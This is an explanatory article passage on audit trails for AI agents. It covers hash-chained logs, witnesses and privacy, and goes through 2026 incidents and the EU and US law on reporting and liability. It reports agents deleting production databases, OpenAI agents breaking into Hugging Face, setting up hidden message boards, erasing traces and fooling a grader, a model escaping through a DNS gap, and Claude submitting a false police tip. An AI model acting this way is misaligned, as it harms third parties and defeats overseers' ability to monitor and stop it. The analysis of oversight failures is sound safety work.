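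The log is protected only up to the last published hash. With one event per second and a hash published every 1,000 events, an operator could still rewrite up to the last 17 minutes. Publishing a hash every ten events shortens that to ten seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $23 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain. They acknowledge that an ordinary timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper if both sides agree on one beforehand. For the shop, e-mailing the latest hash to the owner every day would give some protection, but it would come too late for a dispute about the last hour.

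### Halo-record

Halo-record is a small Python package that applies this design. A developer adds one line of code to an agent, and the package writes a record for each tool call, model call, data access and approval. It can also import logs from a gateway or other monitoring software, and it labels each record with its origin.

According to halo-record's documentation, the package puts each record in a standard form so that changes in spacing or field order don't alter the hash. It includes the previous record's hash, or 64 zeros for the first record, and computes SHA-256 over the whole. Anyone can repeat the calculation without a key or an account. A demonstration creates logs for a fictional vendor, and the user can delete a line to see the check fail.

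An operator who holds the whole chain can edit it and then rebuild it, as the altered approval in the shop's log shows. A commenter on Hacker News asked Kuan what would prevent this. The documentation claims that a chain proves nobody edited or reordered the records, even if the operator holds it, but it also says that an operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain".

Kuan's remedy is a witness, an outside party that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash but never receives the records themselves. In the shop's case, a witness that held the count 4 and the hash b356 would expose both the altered approval and the missing deletion. Kuan told the commenters that customers would have to insist on these checkpoints, and that a vendor who skipped one would be noticeable.

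The customer has to trust the witness, and another commenter noted that no well-known organization offers to be one. Zorz reported that Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness, so the free part of halo-record is useful mainly with a service that Kuan would like to sell. But the protocol is open, and a customer can run a witness for free.

A witness can show that records the vendor once reported are still there, but not that the recorder captured every action. An action the recorder missed adds nothing to the count or the hash, so the check still passes. The documentation also describes the witness as a check on completeness, which overstates what it can do.

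### What an intact chain does not prove

Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can be intact even when the records in it are incomplete or false. They added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, then made aider falsify those records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

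Careful reading doesn't reliably catch tampering either. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then asked people and language models to identify the altered copies. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37%. Two models caught 49%. A third model caught 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched records.

A second log, which the harness could not write to, worked much better. In it, the researchers recorded the agent's traffic with the model and the processes and files on its machine. They then checked this log and the agent's own record against each other. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It flagged no invented content in the untouched records, and everything it reported missing from them was a tool call that SWE-agent had dropped. The tasks were short, at seven minutes or less, and the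 method assumes that whoever runs the second log is honest. Comparing that log with the model provider's copies can test this assumption, and here the two matched for all 708 model calls.

Comparing two incomplete logs can give an estimate of how many actions neither recorded. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose a gateway recorded 80 actions and the target system recorded 50, with 40 in both. The gateway recorded 40 of the target's 50, or 80%, so its 80 actions are probably about 80% of the total, which would be roughly 100. The two logs together contain 90, which leaves about ten that neither recorded.

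Theodoro tried this on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down and restarting the logging software. The estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, but in only 10 without a record of the final state of the systems the agents had changed.

The method works only if the logs miss actions independently, and nothing in its output shows when they don't. In a simulation where the logs were a fifth more likely to miss actions that left no trace in the final state, the range was right less than 19% of the time. The method is therefore useful for checking a well-designed system but can't make up for poor design.

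A complete record can still contain a false reason. If a model writes that it deleted the orders because they looked like test data, a sound chain shows that it wrote this at 14:03, but not that this was the real reason. Even the ledger in *Hearsay* could hold a falsehood. When Dai and colleagues changed a failed test result to a pass before the model received it, the log of model traffic recorded the false result. Only the separate record of the test program's exit code exposed it.

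An audit trail also needs separate evidence of authorisation. Zhao describes an invented company that requires a person to approve every external e-mail with an attachment. Its agent sends a document to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the chat window, and the agent logs the click. But the company's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no approval for sending that file to that recipient. The agent's log is accurate, but the e-mail still broke the rule. The click shows only that somebody using the account confirmed something, and no log can show what they understood.

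In the shop, the record of the owner's approval would settle the matter only if it named the database and came from software the vendor didn't control. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) complains more broadly that developers design agent logs for debugging. A log can show that an agent sent a message but not which request justified sending it to that person.

### Secrets, privacy and storage

A log of everything an agent handled also contains its passwords. *Soei* (2026) analyzed five months of one developer's work with coding agents and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of 45 sessions. They appeared in 1,326 raw records, including 654 of the agents' messages and 628 sets of tool arguments. Most were probably repeats or false matches, since the high-confidence matches contained only five distinct tokens. Anyone who stole the log could still use those five if they worked, and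 a single token was enough for the agent in the PocketOS incident.

Credentials can also leak from a log to the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 add-ons for agents and found security problems in 520 of them. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerable patterns, because agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints back into the model's input. Anyone who can talk to the agent may then be able to get the credentials by asking for them.

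To keep secrets out of an audit trail, a tool can remove them before writing the record. The tool in *Soei* does this, and a search for secrets in its finished log found no matches. Halo-record stores a hash of each argument and a summary with recognizable secrets and personal data removed. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail.

This protects customers, but it can also remove what an investigator needs. If the shop's log held only a hash of the deletion command, nobody could read the database's name from it. Somebody who suspected `shop_live` could hash the full command with that name and compare the result with the logged hash. People can also guess and check phone numbers and other short personal data this way, so hashing them is weaker protection than it looks. Sharif suggests keeping any raw data that developers need in a separate system with tighter access.

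Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key. An operator can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This works while the operator cooperates, but a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could decrypt everything in it.

Deleting personal data on request is difficult because removing a record breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by chaining hashes of the content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the content, keep the hashes, and still have a chain that passes its check. The erasure is added as a new record, so nobody can use a privacy request to hide an embarrassing deletion without leaving a record. But investigators lose any erased details that would have helped them.

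An audit trail takes too little computing time and storage for either to be a serious objection. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. At that size, the 17,613 actions that Hugging Face recovered would take up about 9 MB. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording was 93 times slower than adding items to a plain list but still handled 44,600 events per second. Nian and colleagues found that a layer that also checked each tool call before allowing it added a median of 8.3 thousandths of a second. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to reply.

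The storage needed depends mostly on how much content the operator keeps. In *Soei*, 76.1 MB of raw transcripts became a 15.2 MB log, which a laptop could verify in about a third of a second. Full copies of prompts, files and query results take far more space, and the operator has to protect them for as long as the law or a customer's contract requires. A small company can easily afford the disk space, but it may find it harder to pay someone to decide who can read the log and to notice when records stop arriving.

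## Would an audit trail have prevented these incidents?

An audit trail would not have prevented any of these incidents by itself, because recording a command does not stop it. Narrow permissions and required approvals can prevent a harmful action, and backups can undo a deletion. An audit trail helps people explain what happened afterwards, but it helps them stop an action midway only if a person or a program reads the record in time and can intervene.

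The time available to intervene varies widely. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, while OpenAI's agents spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's servers.

### The deletions were too fast for a human reader

If Crane had been watching a live log of his agent's tool calls, he would have had nine seconds to read the request, recognize the volume's ID as the production one, and find a way to block the command. Even the emergency stop that OpenAI announced in November can take 35 seconds. Other measures could have helped more in all four public database cases.

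| Case | What could have prevented the deletion | What restored the data |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A login that could not write to the live database | Replit's rollback |
| DataTalks.Club | A check of which servers the command would delete | A snapshot that AWS staff found |
| PocketOS | A token that could not delete volumes | Railway's recovery |
| Lemos | A test login that did not work on the live database | Not recorded |

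An agent's audit trail is also a poor substitute for a backup. The log from the online shop would show that the agent deleted 5,210 rows, but not what was in them. Crane pieced together his customers' bookings from payment histories and calendars, which are records of the business, not of the agent.

Least privilege is the most dependable of the preventive measures because it works even when the agent guesses wrong and nobody is paying attention. But users can only choose narrow permissions if the provider offers them, and Railway apparently did not. Users also have to know what the agent will need. An audit trail can help with that and so prevent harm, though slowly. After a month, the log would show which permissions the agent had used, and the owner could remove the others. If somebody at PocketOS had compared what the token was for with what it could do, they might have replaced it before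 April.

Requiring a person's approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Grigorev let his agent run the command that destroyed his course platform because the proposal looked sensible. The PocketOS request contained an ID and no reference to production, so a person asked to approve it in the middle of a staging task might well have agreed. A useful approval request would include the database's name, a warning that customers were using it, and the number of rows to be deleted. Such requests would also have to be rare, because most people will soon stop reading them if an agent asks for permission at every step of a long session.

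A second model can do some of this checking. OpenAI recommends that users of its coding tool Codex turn on "auto-review", in which another model examines any tool call that needs extra permissions before it runs. The reviewer can block the call or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But breaking into another company's servers is easier to recognize as wrong than deleting a database that looks like a test copy.

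### OpenAI had warnings before the attack

The attack on Hugging Face left plenty of time to act. OpenAI later found that an agent had written the first stray file to Artifactory on 20 April, almost twelve weeks before agents first read files from Hugging Face's servers. Staff or security software noticed something wrong at least four times between that date and the end of July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
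|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A port sweep, meaning a scan for ways into other machines | Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Signs of a break-in after Artifactory failed | The security team took Artifactory offline, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
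| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory's access roles | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The 27 June alert was the clearest missed chance. The responders already knew about the message board, so a better record would have added little of importance. They needed a rule requiring the run to stop until someone could show it was safe.

In the July outage, too, records existed but nobody made proper use of them. OpenAI preserved the failed server's storage, presumably including the notes agents had left there, but resumed testing before the leaders in charge understood the notes' significance.

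The delay after the alert also made the 19 July incident worse. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not know at first that the hacking test was the source, and they began stopping it at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account.

Hugging Face may have had early signs too. According to Losey's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, co-founder Thomas Wolf said strong indications of an intrusion began on 11 July. That was a Saturday, so the signs may have sat in the logs until a person studied them on the Monday.

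OpenAI may be too optimistic in estimating that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It used hindsight to improve the monitor in its later reviews, specifically to catch the kinds of behavior seen in this attack. The people who received an alert would also have had to be prepared to stop the test, and in June they were not.

### Seven billion logs

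OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace said at the Black Hat conference that the company had AI agents scan over seven billion logs after the attack. A person reading one log per second would need more than 220 years to get through them. The investigation used three million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI models), which Fortune (2026) valued at $4 million to $15 million, most likely around $7 million.

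AI made the search possible, but the search was not very reliable. In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) quotes Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, who found that the models' analysis was "often missing key details", wrong or overconfident. Kahn takes this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to have models monitor agents' written reasoning. He prefers strict permissions and live network monitoring, which companies use against dishonest employees.

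Kahn is right to put permissions first, but Greenblatt's complaint is a stronger argument against relying on AI to investigate incidents than against relying on it to raise alarms. An investigator has to get the order of events and the agents' motives right, whereas a monitor only has to detect that an agent is using somebody else's password, and it can refer the case to a person even if its explanation is poor. Network monitoring also depends on staff acting on its alerts. It produced the 27 June alert, and staff let the run continue.

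Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* uses material left in public to document that agents also tried to remove traces of their work. These attempts are the argument for storing records beyond an agent's reach. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its monitors and graders read. But secure storage would not have helped with the roughly 10% of agent activity logs that, according to Kahn, OpenAI had failed to keep.

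### Claude's false tip to the police

Anthropic also took a long time to find out what its agents had done. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

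In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did not mislead any detectives. But Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Submitting a web form can take a single tool call, so someone watching a live log would probably have been too late to stop it, but someone who read the log the next morning could still have phoned the police and had the tip withdrawn. An audit trail is useful for correcting this kind of mistake if someone reads it promptly. Anthropic presumably had a record of the run all along, since it later identified the model and what the model had submitted.

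According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had already reviewed more than 141,000 old records that summer and disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The review found the break-ins after they had happened, whereas checking the connection could have prevented them.

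OpenAI had a similar delay with an Australian government site. One of its agents got around restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

### Faster alarms and a central halt

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first changed who gets an alert and what they must do about it. In its August report, it set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity, with somebody on call at all hours for the worst cases. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which was not the default on 27 June. The whole process should take about an hour at most, which is far too slow to stop a database deletion but fast enough to interrupt an attack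 that lasts days.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* puts the computing power needed for the monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. Recording the agents' actions takes almost no computing power by comparison.

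The new arrangements soon failed. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI had a record and a prompt alert that someone had seen, but no working way to stop the agent quickly. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

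OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central way to halt its research systems, which the company announced in November. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the process in more detail. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is restored.

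This would have been very useful on 20 September, but it cannot recall a command that an agent has already sent. It also would not necessarily stop a script that an agent had left running, like the ones some agents set up in July.

OpenAI has therefore also tried to keep agents from getting out at all. It now trains its most advanced ("frontier") models without live internet access, a change Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes the change in a wider set of safeguards. If monitors detect a model online, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the paper.

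The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have internet access either, so the rule matters less than how well OpenAI enforces it. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the new environment to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for OpenAI to find these flaws in a deliberate test, but they are also a reason to keep the alarms and the halt.

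Narrower permissions would have helped somewhat in this case too. OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory credential, which let them write files as well as fetch packages. The agents used it to build their first message board, without needing to exploit a flaw. A read-only credential would have prevented that board but not the one in July, because by then OpenAI had removed the shared credential and the agents had found a way to write without logging in.

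*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which Anthropic added to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags before the tool call runs, which is earlier than any halt would act, then ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

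### What an audit trail is good for

The case for audit trails is strongest when nobody knows whose agent did something. In September, the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into the US Education Department's civil rights website. When TechSpot covered the report, OpenAI had not confirmed it. An operator's records could show whether its agents were responsible. If OpenAI had kept a searchable list of every outside address its agents contacted, it could have looked for Hugging Face on the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Instead, OpenAI took four days to make the connection.

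An agent's name is poor evidence of who did what. Losey describes agents on the message board realizing that anyone could post under any name and discussing whether to sign their messages cryptographically. The shared credential caused a similar problem for OpenAI, since it would have made many agents indistinguishable in Artifactory. A good audit trail would give each run its own identity and record that identity with every action.

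Stored records also let a company test a safeguard before relying on it. OpenAI could check its monitors and its auto-review model against the Hugging Face attack because it still had transcripts of the agents' actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) now lists tests on recorded incidents among its methods. Such testing may be the most valuable use of an audit trail for preventing harm, although it only helps with future incidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes including investigations of past incidents in the safety documentation required before a frontier training run continues.

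A record could also discourage careless deployment. People have a reason to think harder about letting a test continue if they know an investigator may later read their decision. Losey argues that a company's response to one incident can become evidence in the next, because it shows what the company knew and what it promised to fix. By that reasoning, OpenAI's August promises would be relevant to the escape on 20 September. The deterrence argument is plausible, but these incidents can't show whether operators with better records take fewer risks.

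Deterrence also depends on whether someone other than the operator can see the record. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces and provide $100 million for cyber defense. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either. OpenAI later published excerpts and let METR and Redwood Research read transcripts, on terms that OpenAI set.

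Finally, a good record can help settle disputes fairly. Fortune (2026) suggested that liability for rogue agents could well fall on the AI company that made them. That company would then want proof of what its customer had approved, and the customer would want assurance that the company had not edited it. Losey points out that records can clear an operator as well as convict one. He wants companies to preserve their staff's decisions along with their agents' actions.

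Such a record could help resolve the PocketOS dispute. It might show whether the agent was in plan mode when it deleted the volume, and how it came to use a production ID. If an independent party had held a trustworthy copy, Cursor could have rebutted the charge, or would have had to admit it, without waiting for Crane to publish the transcript.

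## What must companies record and report?

As of December 2026, no AI law in the EU, California or New York required PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic to keep a record of what the coding agent did. The EU has enacted a logging requirement, but it does not apply yet and will cover few coding agents when it does. Some incident-reporting requirements are already in force, mainly for developers of the most capable models.

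### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, and only these have to keep logs. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk.

An ordinary coding agent is often not a high-risk system. Fixing a shop's confirmation e-mails and cleaning up a test database are not on the list of high-risk uses. The classification depends on the use, not on the model's power, so the same agent could become part of a high-risk system if a company had it score job applicants.

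Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) and the deployer (the organization that uses it in its work) must each keep the logs they control. They must do so for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The Act doesn't require a hash chain or an outside witness, so a log that its keeper could edit might still comply.

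These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A vendor who tells customers in 2026 that EU law already requires them to log their agents is therefore wrong. Under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

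### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, but only ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's draft guidance, which Latham & Watkins summarizes, also counts indirect harm, such as a wrong medical analysis that hurts a patient only after a doctor acts on it.

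The July amendment postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but not the reporting duty in Article 73. That duty has therefore been in force since August, but it applies to few systems, if any.

Article 55 matters more for OpenAI. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. A voluntary code of practice suggests five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission does not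 treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

Whether Article 55 covered the Hugging Face attack depends on which model carried it out. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers its research model, which ran most of the attacking agents. But the company had released GPT-5.6 Sol two days before agents first read files from Hugging Face's servers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues that the reporting duty applies because OpenAI released this model in Europe.

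Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the attack was reportable, but warn that future attacks may not be. If the research model had carried out the same break-in alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report it. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, cep contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones, and asks the Commission to clarify its rules.

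### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its own law, SB 53, that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a few companies do. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. These larger developers must normally send Cal OES a quarterly summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally,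 according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents. Neither law specifies how a company should log an agent's actions.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported under both laws and a similar one in Illinois. All three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke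 it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Nobody has reported an injury or damage on that scale from the attack, so deception is the remaining ground for requiring a report. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood Research have since documented the agents' efforts to fool a grader, which makes deception easier to argue. OpenAI could still reply that this grader did not exist, or that grading is not monitoring.

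It would be harder to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could reasonably find it alarming that hundreds of agents together took over another company's servers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most AI improvements also raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that this incident was far from mass injury.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full findings 16 days later. No court is known to have interpreted the clause.

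SB 53 would not have required anyone to report the PocketOS agent's deletion of a customer database, even if the data had been lost for good. The agent injured nobody, caused nothing like $1 billion in damage and is not known to have deceived Anthropic.

The law most likely to require a report of a wiped database is the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, which is not specific to AI. Under the GDPR, the accidental destruction or loss of personal data is a breach, and the company responsible for the data has 72 hours to tell the regulator unless the loss is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If a similar accident affected renters in Europe, the software company would have to tell the rental firms, which would have to decide whether they must report it. US state data breach laws mostly concern someone obtaining personal data, so a deletion alone would usually not count.

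| Rule | Attack on Hugging Face | Deleted customer database |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Usually no |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Probably, because a released model took part | Probably not, unless the harm to property is serious |
| SB 53 | No, according to a California official, but arguable | No |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| GDPR | Only if the agents reached personal data | Often, if it held personal data |

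### What authorities did after the attack

The United States has no federal law requiring companies to report such incidents. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September that Congress had not defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one. The White House's unpublished framework for AI companies had no process for public reporting either.

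Hugging Face reported the break-in to the authorities, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that doing so was mandatory. If he is right, Hugging Face had to report the attack, but the company whose agents carried it out arguably did not, at least in the United States. Alabama opened an official investigation, according to the AI-written summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

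OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and later filed a report on the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the second report but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the agents began posting on the wiki in May and the EU's AI Act forbids undue delay in reporting.

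The Commission had not opened a formal investigation, although The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) described its response as one. On 1 September it said it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, a step that The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes as preliminary. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient.

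On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. That was still the position on 6 December.

A violation could cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such research. No court has ruled on the question.

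### Delangue's call for mandatory disclosure

In a CBS News interview on 2 August (*Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"*, 2026), Delangue called for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by AI agents, going further than his July request for OpenAI's traces. He wanted the disclosed traces to show separately what the engineers asked the agents to do and what steps the agents then took. Readers could then judge whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI had made the mistake.

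The distinction is useful. In the Hugging Face case, the first part would show that the agents had been told to use only the specified flaw, and the second part would show that they did something else. But a trace starts when the run starts, so it would not show that OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, which may have been as important as any instruction an engineer gave that week.

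AI companies can fairly object that full traces would reveal trade secrets, including their prompts, tools and test methods. Arnold and Llerena propose clear confidentiality rules, and would let companies combine their reports and remove their names. A confidential report to a regulator would protect most secrets, but it would give other companies less to learn from, and helping them learn was much of Delangue's purpose.

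Publishing traces could also cause further attacks, because the agents' messages contained working credentials and methods for exploiting unfixed flaws. Arnold and Llerena suggest that if fast reporting would hinder the response, a company could send a short notice first and the details after the incident. That would also leave time to fix the flaws before anyone published them.

The burden on small firms depends on who has to report, which Delangue did not specify. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all companies, public and private, he answered, "More transparency." SB 53 avoids the problem by covering only the biggest developers. Small firms could manage a wider rule if it covered only break-ins to other people's systems, because their coding agents should rarely cause one. Requiring every small business to publish its agents' full logs would be excessive, since those logs contain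 customers' data and passwords.

OpenAI also has an interest here. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request may be sincere, but a company of OpenAI's size can also afford compliance staff more easily than a new competitor.

### Agent logs as evidence

A company may need logs in court even if it has no duty to keep them. In the United States, once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, and a judge can penalize it for losing them. Routine deletion is a risk because software that erases logs after 30 days may do so before anyone consults a lawyer.

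Losey, who writes about electronic evidence, would preserve the raw records along with the model's version, its permissions and the alerts that staff saw. If a company used AI to reconstruct an attack, he would keep that work too, since the other side may want to check it. He also distinguishes an agent's written reasoning from the messages it sent to other agents. Both can show how an incident developed, but only the messages could have influenced other agents.

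US federal courts let a party authenticate a digital copy with a hash and a qualified person's certification. The hash shows only that the copy matches the original log, so the opposing side can still challenge how the software captured the records and who could edit them.

The PocketOS agent's "confession" would be hard to use as evidence in court, and the record of the deletion command would be much stronger. US hearsay rules cover statements by people, and courts have admitted ordinary machine output, such as an automatically placed marker on a map, without treating it as hearsay. Whoever offers such output must still show that the machine produces reliable results. A language model's explanation of its own behavior would probably fail that test, although no court is known to have decided the point.

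### Who pays for the damage?

For most losses, a contract determines who pays before any court gets involved. Software companies' contracts commonly exclude liability for lost data and cap any other liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the online shop's owner paid her agent's vendor $50 a month, she could recover at most $600, even if the agent had destroyed years of order records. A perfect audit trail might prove the vendor was at fault and still not raise the cap.

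In a case like PocketOS's, the rental firms would claim against PocketOS, because that is the company they paid. PocketOS could then try to recover money from Railway or Cursor, within the limits of its contracts with them. It might have no contract with Anthropic if it bought the model through Cursor. Cursor's advertised guardrails could matter because a customer may argue that it relied on a specific promise that Cursor did not keep. Courts have not settled whether standard liability caps still apply when an agent bypasses a control that its maker advertised.

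Without a contract, a victim would normally have to prove negligence, meaning that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Many US courts limit such claims when the loss is purely financial. Courts can also reduce an award because of the claimant's own carelessness, so PocketOS's exposed token and missing second backup would count against it.

Hugging Face might have a better claim than PocketOS. It had not bought the agents that attacked it, so no purchase contract capped the damages, and OpenAI's warnings in May and June made the harm easier to foresee. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could still dispute whether it was careless and how much the attack cost. Delangue said in July that he was not suing, according to TechSpot's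 *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

US anti-hacking law is a poorer fit because it generally requires intentional access. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, and no court has decided whether an agent's written plan can count as its operator's intent. Other companies involved could face claims too. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* points to the Modal customer whose exposed program the agents used. That customer was a victim, but a lawyer for Hugging Face might ask why the program had no login.

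The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for data they use professionally, so the directive could help someone whose agent deleted the family photos but not PocketOS. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, which makes existing logs hard to withhold. But the directive does not require companies to create logs, so a company that kept none may have nothing to hand over.
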